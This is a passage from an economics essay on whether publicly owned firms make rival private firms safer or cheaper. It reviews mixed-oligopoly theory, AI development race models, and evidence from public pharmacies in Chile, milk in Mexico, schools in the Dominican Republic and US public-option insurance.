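The last assumption to change is that the firms compete. *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion* (Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho, 2020) uses the same demand and cost functions on a smaller scale, but its public firm cares about customers and its own profit, not its rival's. If it gives customers and profit equal weight, it makes 50 units in our example, the private firm makes 16.7, and the price is $33.30. If the two can make a deal, each makes 33.3 units. The price stays the same, but total production costs fall by $278, and the firms split the saving equally.

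When a public firm's weight on consumers' surplus is below about 0.39, it and the private firm act like an ordinary cartel, cutting output and raising the price. Mota and colleagues point out that real cartels have included public firms. In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined fourteen banks for sharing commercial data from 2002 to 2013, and the largest was state-owned. The case doesn't establish that bank's aims, but it shows that competition authorities can't assume a public firm will compete.

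### The public firm's motives

De Fraja and Delbono's public firm maximizes the sum of consumers' surplus and profits, including its rivals' profits, with full knowledge of demand and every firm's costs. A government that knew this much might not need to own a firm. If it paid both firms in the first example a subsidy of $33.30 per unit, each would make 33.3 units, the best possible outcome, whether or not one of them was public. Poyago-Theotoky calls this the privatisation neutrality theorem. The theorem can fail when some of the private firms are foreign or the public firm has different costs, and the subsidies in the example would total $2,222. Still, the case for public ownership has to rest on something the government can't do with subsidies, such as finding out what production actually costs.

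Some of the models assume incomplete information about costs. In *Public Firms as Regulatory and Auditing Instruments*, each firm knows its own costs but not the others', and costs tend to move together, so the public firm also disciplines the industry through the information it provides. Harris and Wiens similarly argued that a government with its own firm learns something about costs in the rest of the industry, while an ordinary regulator may have to rely on what companies tell it. In this respect, a public competitor serves the same purpose as a yardstick in a regulated monopoly.

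The assumption about motives is harder to defend. De Donder notes that most of the models leave out the failings of government, such as weak control over officials and political pressure. They also count a dollar for a poor customer the same as a dollar for a rich shareholder. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* argues that a firm that cares less about profit may be even more willing than a private firm to disadvantage its competitors or keep new ones out, because it worries less about losing profit. In the model, the public firm sells more because society gains from it, but a manager who simply wanted a bigger organisation might do the same, and would keep going even after price had fallen to marginal cost.

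Even the firm's official objective can be a poor guide to what the government that owns it wants. The economist White showed in 2002, in work that both surveys describe, that a government may do best by giving its firm an objective different from its own, because the private rival will react to the firm's objective. A government that mainly wanted profits could sensibly run a firm that seemed to favour customers.

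Poyago-Theotoky treats mixed oligopoly as a mature field after more than thirty years of such variations, but finds no clear consensus on whether public firms are a good way to regulate a market, because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions. The prediction about price is more robust than the one about welfare. In most of these models, the price falls when an efficient public firm wants to sell more than a private one would, unless free entry cancels the effect.

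All these examples also assume that every firm makes the same product, so a private firm can respond to a public rival only by changing how many units it makes. In models of competition over quality or research, it could also make better units or take less care over them.

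## Competition on quality, safety and speed

A private firm can match its public rival's quality or sell something worse and cheaper to buyers who care less about quality. In economic models, it often chooses the worse, cheaper product, so even if a public firm is careful, its private rivals may be less so.

### Why firms spread out along the quality scale

Suppose all buyers agree that higher quality is better but differ in how much they will pay for it. A buyer with taste t who pays p for a product of quality s gains

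t × s − p

The firms choose quality first and price afterwards, since price is easier to change. If both chose the same quality, all buyers would go to the cheaper seller, and the price would fall until neither firm made a profit on a sale. If one product is better than the other, most buyers have a clear preference at any likely prices, and both firms can charge more than cost. Firms therefore choose different qualities to avoid a price war.

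For example, suppose buyers' tastes are spread evenly from 2 to 3, and a product of quality s costs s²/2 to make. The best product for a buyer with taste t has quality t, because any further quality would cost more than it is worth to that buyer. With only two products, it is best to sell quality 2.25 to the less demanding half of the buyers and 2.75 to the rest. Two private firms would choose 1.75, which is lower than any buyer would want if prices equaled cost, and 3.25, which is higher.

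If the government owns one of the firms and tells it to maximise welfare, the qualities become 2.25 and 2.75, which is the best arrangement. The public firm keeps its profit per unit equal to its rival's, so their prices differ by exactly the difference in cost. Buyers then choose whichever product suits them better. A private firm that made a plainer product would lose more buyers than it would against a private rival, so it has less reason to make one.

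Grilo (1994), in *Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation*, proved that a public firm competing with a private one on quality can bring about the social optimum. The proof assumes that both firms have the same technology, that the cost of a unit rises with its quality but not with the number sold, and that every consumer buys one of the two products. Poyago-Theotoky reports that Laine and Ma later found the result also depends on how consumers' taste for quality is distributed. Roughly, for the result to hold when the public firm sells the lower-quality product, the number of consumers with a taste above a given level, divided by the number at that level, must change linearly as the level rises. An even spread of tastes meets this condition, but many other distributions don't.

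If some people would rather buy nothing, the market can't reach the optimum, because any price above cost keeps out buyers who would have paid the cost. The public firm also charges more than cost, because if only its rival did, too many buyers would choose the public product just for its lower price. Even so, a public firm narrows the quality gap, brings in more buyers and raises welfare, as Lutz and Pezzino (2010) explain in summarising this work in *Mixed oligopoly, vertical product differentiation and fixed quality-dependent costs*.

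In theory, either a public firm or its private competitor may sell the better product. Delbono, Denicolò and Scarpa (1991) found both outcomes possible in *Quality Choice in a Vertically Differentiated Mixed Duopoly*, but if the public firm can choose its quality first, it sells the better product. Schools may show both outcomes. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model, fitted to data from two countries, in which public schools have lower standards than private ones in the United States and higher standards in Italy.

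### When quality comes from research

In the example above, better quality made each unit more expensive. For software or a new drug, most of the cost of quality is research, which a firm pays for once however many customers it has. Lutz and Pezzino modelled this case. Their public firm chooses its quality to maximise welfare, but its managers then set prices or quantities to maximise profit, as the managers of a public hospital might. The table gives the resulting qualities on a scale where 100 is the better product of two private firms competing on price:

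| | Better product | Plainer product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms compete on price** | | |
| Two private firms | 100 | 19 |
| Public firm makes the better product | 148 | 21 |
| Public firm makes the plainer product | 110 | 53 |
| **Firms compete on quantity** | | |
| Two private firms | 99 | 36 |
| Public firm makes the better product | 148 | 30 |
| Public firm makes the plainer product | 99 | 16 |

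A public firm at the high-quality end of the market makes a product about 50% better than a private firm would in its place. The private rival's quality changes much less, rising from 19 to 21 if the firms compete on price and falling from 36 to 30 if they compete on quantity. Welfare is higher than with two private firms, mainly because the public firm's customers get a better product.

A public firm can raise its rival's quality more when it sells the lower-quality product. If the firms compete on price, the public firm makes a much better basic product than a private firm would, and its private rival improves its own product by 10 per cent to keep it distinct. A legal minimum standard set to maximise welfare would have the same effect. However, the public firm loses money. If the firms compete on quantity instead, the public firm makes a worse basic product than a private firm would. This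 raises welfare slightly, but only because the private rival's extra profit outweighs what customers lose.

These models rank every product on one scale. But an AI system can be safer than its rivals and also less capable, so some buyers would consider a cautious public developer's product worse. A private developer could compete for those buyers on capability and leave the rest to the public developer.

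### Precautions that protect outsiders

The quality models count only buyers and sellers. Economists have studied harm to other people mostly in models of pollution, which Poyago-Theotoky also surveys. In a typical one, each unit a firm makes causes one unit of pollution unless the firm pays to clean it up. If it makes q units, cleans up a of them at a cost of z(a) and pays a tax of τ on each unit of pollution that remains, its profit is

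P × q − c(q) − z(a) − τ(q − a)

where c(q) is the cost of production. The firm goes on cleaning until the next unit would cost more than the tax it saves, so

z′(a) = τ

If z(a) is a²/2 and the tax is $10, the private firm cleans up 10 units. Without a tax it cleans up none, whatever the public firm does. Customers can't tell a clean firm's product from a dirty one's, or don't mind, so a private firm loses no sales by polluting. A public firm can still reduce pollution by cleaning up its own production and taking business from dirtier rivals.

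A public firm is also useful alongside a tax. An emission tax leads firms to cut output as well as pollution, and output is already too low when there are few sellers. In one model in the survey, a public firm makes up part of the shortfall, so privatising it is worthwhile only when there are many private firms. In another, a fully public firm, a subsidy for cleaning up and a tax on output together produce the best possible outcome. In both models, the private firms clean up because the government pays them to or taxes them if they don't.

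### When a private firm would match

Some customers do care about safety, for their own protection or on principle, and courts can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes. A private firm will match a public rival's precaution if

margin × revenue it would otherwise lose + legal cost avoided > cost of the precaution

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a private firm with revenue of $100 million a year and a margin of 40 per cent, so that losing $1 of sales costs it 40 cents of profit. A public rival adopts a precaution that would cost the private firm $6 million a year:

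| | Profit kept | Legal cost avoided | Total | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of customers would leave for the safer rival | $4m | none | $4m | No |
| The firm would also face legal costs | $4m | $3m | $7m | Yes |
| The rival's product is good enough for only half of those customers | $2m | $3m | $5m | No |

With no legal cost, the firm would break even on the precaution only if 15 per cent of customers were ready to leave. If the legal cost were more than $6 million, the firm would take the precaution even without a public competitor. But a public firm can also raise the legal cost, because injured people can use its records to show that the precaution was practical, as in the tugboat radio case.

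The amount a firm loses when customers leave depends on its margin as much as on how many leave. An AI developer spends most of its money training a model before its first sale, so it may save little when a customer leaves. If its margin were 80 per cent, losing 10 per cent of its customers would cost it $8 million, and it would match the public firm without any threat of a lawsuit.

The firm may also have a cheaper way to keep its customers. Suppose they would all stay if it cut its price by 2 per cent, which would cost it $2 million. In the second row of the table, doing nothing costs the firm $7 million and taking the precaution costs $6 million. Cutting the price would cost only $5 million, including $3 million in legal costs, so the firm would do that and remain less safe. Buyers would be happy, but people outside the market would get no protection.

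The illustration includes the financial cost of a precaution but not the delay it causes. A firm that expects most of the profit to go to whoever finishes first may be much less willing to lose six months than $6 million.

### A public firm in a research race

Firms can spend too much on research when the winner takes everything. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and a laboratory that spends $30 million has a 60 per cent chance of making it. One laboratory is a good investment. If a second does the same work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 84 per cent. The second laboratory adds $24 million of expected value and costs $30 million, so society is worse off. But if the two share the reward equally when both succeed, the second laboratory can expect $42 million, a profit of $12 million, because $18 million of its expected reward is money the first would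 otherwise have won.

A public laboratory that counted only what it added to private firms' work would stay out of the race or do less research. Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, showed that when a public firm races a private one, each invests less than it would if both were private. The innovation arrives later on average, but society is better off because the firms waste less on duplicated work.

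This result holds only if nobody can copy the winner. Poyago-Theotoky points out that imitation is often easy, and that firms then do too little research because each would rather wait and copy. In her model of that situation, a public firm helps by doing research that private firms would not. A public laboratory might therefore slow a race for a discovery that the winner can keep to itself, but speed up work on one that everyone can copy. Neither model includes accidents, so delay is only a drawback in both. If the technology is dangerous and the extra time makes it safer, the case for a public firm that slows the race is stronger.

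### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

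A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

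s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from being a careless winner and takes more risk.

For teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

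Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In this table, more information also increases the danger. A team that knows it is well ahead can be careful, but one that knows its rival is close behind will cut its safety to stay in front. When enmity is lower, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but it is always safest for them to know nothing.

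### Adding a public team to the race

A simplified version shows what a public team would change. Everyone knows every team's capability, and a private team with a capability of 5 wants above all to win. It can afford any level of safety that keeps its net speed, which is capability minus safety, above that of its fastest rival:

| Rivals | Fastest rival's net speed | Safety the private team can afford |
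|---|---|---|
| A reckless team of capability 4.5 | 4.5 | just under 0.5 |
| A fully safe public team of 4.5, replacing the reckless one | 3.5 | 1 |
| Both of these teams | 4.5 | just under 0.5 |
| A fully safe public team of 5.5, with no reckless team | 4.5 | just under 0.5 |

A public team makes a private competitor safer only if it replaces the reckless team that the competitor is racing against. If the public team joins the race and the reckless team stays in it, the private competitor still has to keep up with the reckless team. To replace the reckless team, the public team would have to take away its money, engineers or customers, or take it over.

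A more capable public team puts the private team under pressure again, even though the public team is perfectly safe. As the public team's capability rises from 5 towards 6, the private team has to give up more and more safety to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to almost 100 per cent. Above 6, the public team wins whatever the private team does, and the danger disappears.

That conclusion depends on how much the private team hates losing, represented by enmity, e, in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Winning with safety s is worth s to the private team, and letting a fully safe public team win is worth 1 − e. With an enmity of 0.5, the private team would rather lose than win with a safety below 0.5, so it gives up once the public team's capability passes 5.5. With an enmity of 0.2, it gives up at 5.2. A public developer could lower enmity by sharing its technology or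 profits with the companies it might beat.

People respond to both of these pressures in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race online in pairs. In each round, a participant could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more immediately. The leader at the end won a prize, but a winner who had taken unsafe steps might lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

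The researchers expected more caution when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. The opponent's last move predicted participants' choices much better. If a participant was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this evidence is weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and participants risked only their own winnings. If the patterns hold for companies, a public developer that never cut corners would give its rivals less reason to do so, though they might take more risks if they fell behind it.

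### When only one laboratory holds back

In the race models discussed so far, each team makes one decision about safety or research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how fast laboratories choose to move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. At full speed, they use 50 per cent, the transition takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. These figures come from a published scenario or are assumptions, so the model is mainly useful for comparing policies.

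When one of the three laboratories goes faster, it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the added danger, because a catastrophe would ruin all three. In Gan's calculation, a laboratory will accept another month's delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, or roughly 8 percentage points when the risk is small. Most of that threshold comes from the better odds of winning the commercial prize by arriving earlier. A rule binding all three would leave their odds unchanged, so a thirtieth of that reduction would be enough to make delay worthwhile. Under such a rule, the laboratories almost stop capability research, the period lasts 69 months, and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

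If only one laboratory holds back, the others slow down only a little:

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' share | Risk if one holds back | Risk if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

None of Gan's laboratories is publicly owned, but a public developer ordered to go slowly would be in the same position as the restrained laboratory. That laboratory's example achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to every laboratory.

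The rivals could also speed up. When one laboratory drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning. Going faster improves a laboratory's odds most when its chance is about even, so a rival whose chance rises from one in three towards one in two gains more from speed. But a laboratory that is likely to win a large prize also has more to lose in a catastrophe. With N laboratories, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a laboratory would be worth without the prize, which is 3 times for three laboratories and 8 times for four.

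The effect of public ownership on risk also depends on whether the government takes over an existing laboratory or starts a new one. Adding a public developer that raced like the three existing laboratories would raise research from 50 to 95 per cent of computing power and the risk from 75 to 81 per cent. Turning one of the three into a restrained public laboratory would lower the risk to 57 per cent.

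Private laboratories that matched a public one's safety work might still undo part of the benefit by going faster. If all three laboratories raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research to 75 per cent by taking computing power from customers. The risk would fall only to 54 per cent. A public developer could also publish safety research for the others to use. If this made everyone's safety work a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept the same speed, but only to 66 per cent if they sped up in response.

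### Firms that watch each other

Gan's laboratories each choose one research share and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time and can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safe level, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

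Two firms that are level with each other, and at the edge of what is safe, can race together or advance together only as fast as safety improves. They do at least as well by keeping to the slower pace if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the average disaster rate from racing, and g is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year at top speed, and safety improves at half the top speed. Slowing to match safety would cut their profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 10 per cent a year.

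Each firm may still be tempted to race ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and hold back without government involvement when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A public developer might have the most influence in this middle range, because a known policy of pausing when its rival paused could lead both to expect restraint.

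The policy would have to let the public developer race when it is behind. In the restrained outcome, when one firm is ahead, the other races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks away can't keep its lead for long. Forbidding the public developer ever to race would remove this deterrent. Pausing while it was behind would also do little good, because the danger depends only on the leading firm's capability.

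Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model for several months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can use the same knowledge to check that the other is still holding back. To make that check, a public developer would need to know what its private rivals had built but not yet released, and owning one laboratory does not give a government access to the others.

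## Measured effects of public competitors in recent markets

During the 2010s, governments in Chile, Mexico and the Dominican Republic opened hundreds of pharmacies, milk shops and schools, respectively, that competed with private ones. Because these opened at different times in different places, economists could compare private sellers that already had a public competitor with those that did not yet have one. This comparison provides better evidence than the electricity rates of the 1930s. Private prices rose slightly in Chile, fell slightly in Mexico and fell by about a third in the Dominican Republic.

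### Public pharmacies in Chile

Three chains have about 80 per cent of Chile's private pharmacy market, and a court found them guilty of collusion after a scandal in 2008. In October 2015 a mayor responded to public anger by opening a public pharmacy, which by law makes no profit. By the end of 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties had one. They charged about a third of the private price for the same drug. Most bought through a state agency that also negotiates for public hospitals, so they paid manufacturers less. Private pharmacies also took large profits, with margins averaging 40 per cent.

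The public pharmacies were much less convenient than private ones. Each county had only one public pharmacy, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. Queues were longer and opening hours were shorter. For a given active ingredient, the public pharmacy stocked about two products, compared with about fifteen in the county's private pharmacies.

*The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly prices and sales from 66 local markets between 2014 and 2018. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies were selling 3.8 per cent less and charging 1 per cent more. Before the openings, prices and sales in these markets had moved in line with those elsewhere. The number of products private pharmacies stocked did not change.

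The people who switched were mostly those with long-term illnesses, who buy the same medicines every month. Private sales of drugs for chronic conditions fell by 4.5 per cent, and sales of other drugs by 2.8 per cent. The researchers estimate that a customer who switched saved $144 a year, while one who stayed paid about $2 more. Because so many people stayed, ignoring the price rise would overstate customers' total savings by more than 60 per cent. In the average county, customers still saved $179,000 a year, slightly more than the $164,000 that the pharmacy lost.

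The main weakness is that mayors decided whether and when to open a pharmacy. Counties that opened one were richer and more populous, and many mayors hurried to open theirs before the local elections of October 2016. Atal and colleagues therefore relied on differences in timing, which were largely unrelated to local drug prices or sales. They also lacked full records of what the public pharmacies sold, so their estimate of savings assumes that people bought the same amount of medicine as before. Both effects were still growing after 18 months.

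### How losing customers can raise a price

A private seller that loses customers has a reason to cut its price and win them back. But if the customers who left were the ones who cared most about price, it also has a reason to charge those who stayed more.

Suppose a private pharmacy buys a medicine for $4 a pack and has 100 customers. Sixty of them will pay up to $10 and forty up to $14. The pharmacy makes a $600 profit if it sells to everyone at $10 and a $400 profit if it sells only to the forty at $14, so it charges $10.

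A public pharmacy then opens across town and sells the same medicine for $5. Sixty of the private pharmacy's customers would pay at most $1 extra to avoid the trip, while the other forty would pay up to $14 for the medicine rather than go. The private pharmacy could keep all of them by charging $6, but its profit would be only $200. It makes twice as much by charging $14 and selling only to the forty. The sixty now pay $5 less than before, and the forty pay $4 more.

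The result changes if the public pharmacy opens next door and keeps the same hours. Now even the forty might pay only $3 extra to stay, so the private pharmacy can charge them no more than $8:

| | Price and profit if it keeps all 100 | Price and profit if it keeps only the 40 | What it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public pharmacy | $10, profit $600 | $14, profit $400 | $10 |
| Public pharmacy across town | $6, profit $200 | $14, profit $400 | $14 |
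| Public pharmacy next door | $6, profit $200 | $8, profit $160 | $6 |

Economists call the outcome in the second row market segmentation, because the public and private sellers serve different kinds of customer. Atal and colleagues think this happened in Chile, though on a much smaller scale because few people switched. Their figures for distance support this, with private prices rising by 0.7 per cent in markets where private pharmacies tended to be close to a public one and by 1.3 per cent where they were farther away. The evidence on product range is unclear, because the paper's text and table contradict each other on whether prices rose more where the public pharmacy stocked fewer products.

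### Cheap milk in Mexico

Mexico's government sells subsidised milk through its own company, Liconsa, at about a third of the average price of private brands. The milk did worse than private brands in a blind tasting. Customers need a ration card and have to queue at a set time, sometimes 6:30 in the morning. Private brands became cheaper, although on the reasoning above they might have raised their prices for people who wouldn't put up with these drawbacks.

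Jiménez-Hernández and Seira (2022), in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?*, studied an expansion in 2013 and 2014, when 437 Liconsa shops opened in the areas they studied. They divided the map into hexagons with five-mile sides and used shopping records from between 6,100 and 8,000 households a month to compare purchases in each hexagon before and after a shop opened. After a year, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy government milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. Most of the new customers were poor. After two years, the average price of private milk had fallen by 2.3 per cent. The number of private products on sale stayed the same.

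The prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereal didn't change when a shop selling government milk opened, so a general fall in local spending probably doesn't explain the lower milk prices. A more serious problem is that the average price of private milk also falls if people choose cheaper brands. In a separate comparison, households that lived 5.8 kilometres closer to a shop paid about 3 per cent less for private milk. For milk of the same type, such as skimmed, lactose-free milk in a plastic bottle, the difference was only a quarter as large, so private companies may have cut their prices by less than 1 per cent. The cuts seem to have been largest for the brands most like government milk, which were 5 per cent cheaper near the shops.

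One possible reason for the difference from Chile is that price-conscious customers still bought some of their milk from private companies. About half of the households that bought government milk in a given month also bought private milk. Liconsa limits each eligible person to four litres a week, so a family that wanted more had to buy a private brand. Private companies therefore still had a reason to keep their prices low.

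Jiménez-Hernández and Seira also modelled what would happen if the government closed the shops and spent the same money on vouchers for private milk. Families would drink about as much milk, but private sellers would capture about a quarter of the subsidy by raising their prices. This is a practical argument for owning a seller instead of subsidising customers, at least where a few companies dominate the market.

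### New public schools in the Dominican Republic

Private schools taught more than 30 per cent of pupils in Dominican cities in the early 2010s. Many public schools were so crowded that they taught in shifts. In 2012 the government ordered 28,000 new classrooms, which would increase the number by 78 per cent. After earlier corruption cases, it assigned the building contracts by lottery. Some contracts went to construction firms and others to individual engineers or architects, who took longer on average to finish, so chance helped to decide which neighbourhoods got their school first.

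In the draft paper *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets*, Dinerstein, Morales and colleagues (2022) used these differences to measure what happened within a kilometre of each new school. The average neighbourhood had three private schools with about 500 pupils between them. Three years after a public school opened, the neighbourhood had lost 0.78 private schools on average, and weaker schools were more likely to close. The surviving private schools cut their enrolment and monthly fees by about a third.

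The surviving private schools also seem to have improved. Their pupils' final-year exam results rose by 0.07 standard deviations after allowing for earlier scores and background. A change in intake probably doesn't explain this, because pupils who moved to the public sector do not appear to have been noticeably stronger or weaker than those who stayed. Test scores across all pupils did not change, however, because the new public schools were slightly worse than the private ones, which cancelled out the gains from better private teaching and the closure of weak schools.

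In the researchers' model, Dominican private schools change their fees most when cheap private schools nearby close. The families from the closed schools care a lot about price and need a new school, so the remaining schools have a reason to cut their fees to attract them. By contrast, Chile's private pharmacies were left with customers who cared less about price.

The evidence on closures and fees is stronger than the evidence on quality. The estimate of exam results doesn't use the lottery, because too few schools had suitable data. The improvement also came as soon as the public school opened, which is odd because final-year results reflect several years of teaching. In an earlier abstract of the project, *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision*, Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero (2019) reported that new public schools raised local pupils' scores, but the 2022 draft finds no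 such effect.

Findings from other countries also differ on how private schools respond. *Crowding in Private Quality* (Andrabi, Bau and colleagues, 2023) found that grants to public schools in Pakistan raised test scores at private schools in the same areas by 0.2 standard deviations. The gain was larger at private schools whose market power was under greater threat. *Public Gains, Private Strains* (2025) found that better public schools in Peru reduced enrolment and test scores at private schools, mainly in less educated areas. The lower scores may not reflect worse teaching, because scores would also fall if the strongest pupils left.

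### Public options in American health insurance

A public option in health insurance traditionally means a plan that the government offers. But according to The Century Foundation, American states now use the term for private plans when the state helps control their premiums or their payments to hospitals. L.A. Care, a county-based public insurer in Los Angeles, is closer to the original idea. It sells plans on California's insurance exchange, the marketplace where people without employer coverage can compare insurers.

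*Association Between a Capitated, Low-cost, County-Based Public Health Insurance Option* reports that premium growth in Los Angeles fell by 4.8 per cent, which saved $345 million from 2019 to 2022. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the change had come in 2017 and found a fall of 4.4 per cent, so growth may have begun to slow before L.A. Care, the public option, could have caused it. The study also covers only one region, where other insurers might have had their own reasons to hold down premiums.

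Colorado launched its public option in 2023. Private insurers run the plans, but the state sets the benefits and a target for the premium. *Colorado Option*, by Monahan, Stovicek and Corlette, reports that insurers had to cut premiums for the first year by 5 per cent from the 2021 level, adjusted for inflation. If an insurer misses its target, the state can hold a public hearing and order hospitals to accept lower payments. About 14 per cent of people on the state's exchange chose one of these plans in 2023, and nearly half did in 2025, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try 'public option' Obamacare plans to reduce coverage costs*.

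Mathematica's *Analysis of the Colorado Option, pursuant to § 10-16-1310, C.R.S* concludes that the targets and the possibility of a hearing led insurers and hospitals to agree on lower payments, although the state never needed a formal hearing. Fierce Healthcare's *State public option plans don't reduce premiums, result in low enrollment* describes a report, prepared for a group of insurers, hospitals and drug companies, which disputes that such plans hold down premiums. Even if Mathematica is right, Colorado is evidence about regulation and the threat of it, because the state doesn't own an insurer that could take customers from private ones.

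Lower premiums also don't always mean lower bills. In 2025, 80 per cent of customers on Colorado's exchange received a federal tax credit, according to *Affordability trade-offs following a public option*. The credit covers the difference between the premium of a benchmark plan and what the government expects a household to pay. Suppose the benchmark costs $400 a month and a household's expected share is $100. Its credit is $300, so a plan priced at $350 costs it $50. If competition lowers the benchmark to $350, the credit falls to $250, and the household pays $100 for the same $350 plan. Taxpayers and customers without a credit still gain.

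### Announcements and actual competition

Dominican private schools responded to new public schools both before and after those schools opened. Some began to close after the government assigned a building project nearby, sometimes before the new school had opened. Two years after the assignment, the share that had closed was 5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. But fees fell only after the public school opened. This makes sense because an owner who expects to lose pupils has little reason to keep investing in a school, and a school that plans to stay open gains nothing by cutting its fees before parents have an alternative.

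Mexican milk companies also waited for the government to raise its price before raising their own. In July 2013 the government announced that it would raise the price of its milk in August. After inflation, the rise was 33 centavos a litre, or about 8 per cent. Private brands went up by 34 centavos in the same week or the week after, which was only about 3 per cent because they were more expensive. The low public price may therefore have been holding private prices down. However, this was a single nationwide change, so there is no unaffected region to compare. The government had also begun paying farmers more two months earlier, which could have raised private companies' costs. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira doubt this explanation because the largest companies control their own supply and the prices of other dairy products did not rise.

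California's plan to sell its own insulin gave rival drug companies nearly three years' notice. The state made a ten-year deal with the nonprofit manufacturer Civica and the drug company Biocon Biologics in early 2023, when officials hoped the state's entry would make prices collapse, Newsday reported. Pens under the state's CalRx label went on sale on 1 January 2026 at $55 for a pack of five. In October 2025, pharmacies were still paying more than $88 for the equivalent pack from Eli Lilly. The announcement had not brought Lilly's price down to the state's by then, though a single price can't show whether Lilly would have charged more without the announcement.

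The CalRx announcement put less pressure on companies than Colorado's rules did. A drug company could wait to see whether California would follow through, whereas an insurer in Colorado had to meet a target each year and knew the state could intervene if the insurer fell short.

### Where private sellers followed

The table sets out the responses in the four markets where a publicly owned seller competed for customers:

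| Market | Public seller's advantage | Private prices | Private quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean pharmacies | Bulk buying and no profit | Rose by 1% | Same number of products |
| Mexican milk | Subsidy of 40–50% of its cost | Fell by up to 2.3% | Same number of products |
| Dominican schools | Public funding and a longer school day | Fell by about a third | Exam results rose slightly, and weak schools closed |
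| Los Angeles health insurance | Low-cost plans | Growth may have slowed | No estimate |

Private sellers did not always cut their prices when a public competitor charged much less. Chile's public pharmacies and Mexico's Liconsa milk shops both charged about a third of the private price, but private prices rose in Chile and fell in Mexico. The size of the public seller may explain part of the difference. The Chilean pharmacies had about 4 per cent of the market by the end of 2018, while Liconsa had 13 per cent of urban milk sales. A new public school in the Dominican Republic had nearly 700 pupils by its third year, more than all the private schools in the average neighbourhood combined.

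In Mexico and the Dominican Republic, private sellers cut prices while they still had price-conscious customers to keep or win. A large public seller could instead take all of those customers and leave private firms free to charge the rest more, so size can't be the whole explanation. Four markets are too few to separate the effect of price-conscious customers from the effect of size, especially because the Dominican government was also expanding public schooling nationwide.

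Quality improved only in the schools, where parents had a direct interest in better teaching and the new competitor threatened private schools' survival. None of these studies measured precautions that protect people other than a firm's customers.

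## Whether public ownership makes a firm safer

A public firm can set an example on safety only if it takes more care than its private rivals. In the United States, publicly owned power plants, hospitals and large water utilities break environmental rules slightly more often than similar private ones, although studies of other facilities have reached different results. The TVA has had serious accidents but has lower carbon emissions than the private utilities around it.

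### Incentives for and against care

A public firm has no shareholders who lose money when it spends on precautions, and the public that owns it includes many of the people an accident would harm. Clean drinking water, for example, protects even people who never drink it, because many waterborne diseases are contagious. Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, points out that an unregulated private supplier would ignore this benefit when deciding how much to spend on treatment. A town acting in all its residents' interests would count it. Open records should help too, because voters who see bad test results can complain.

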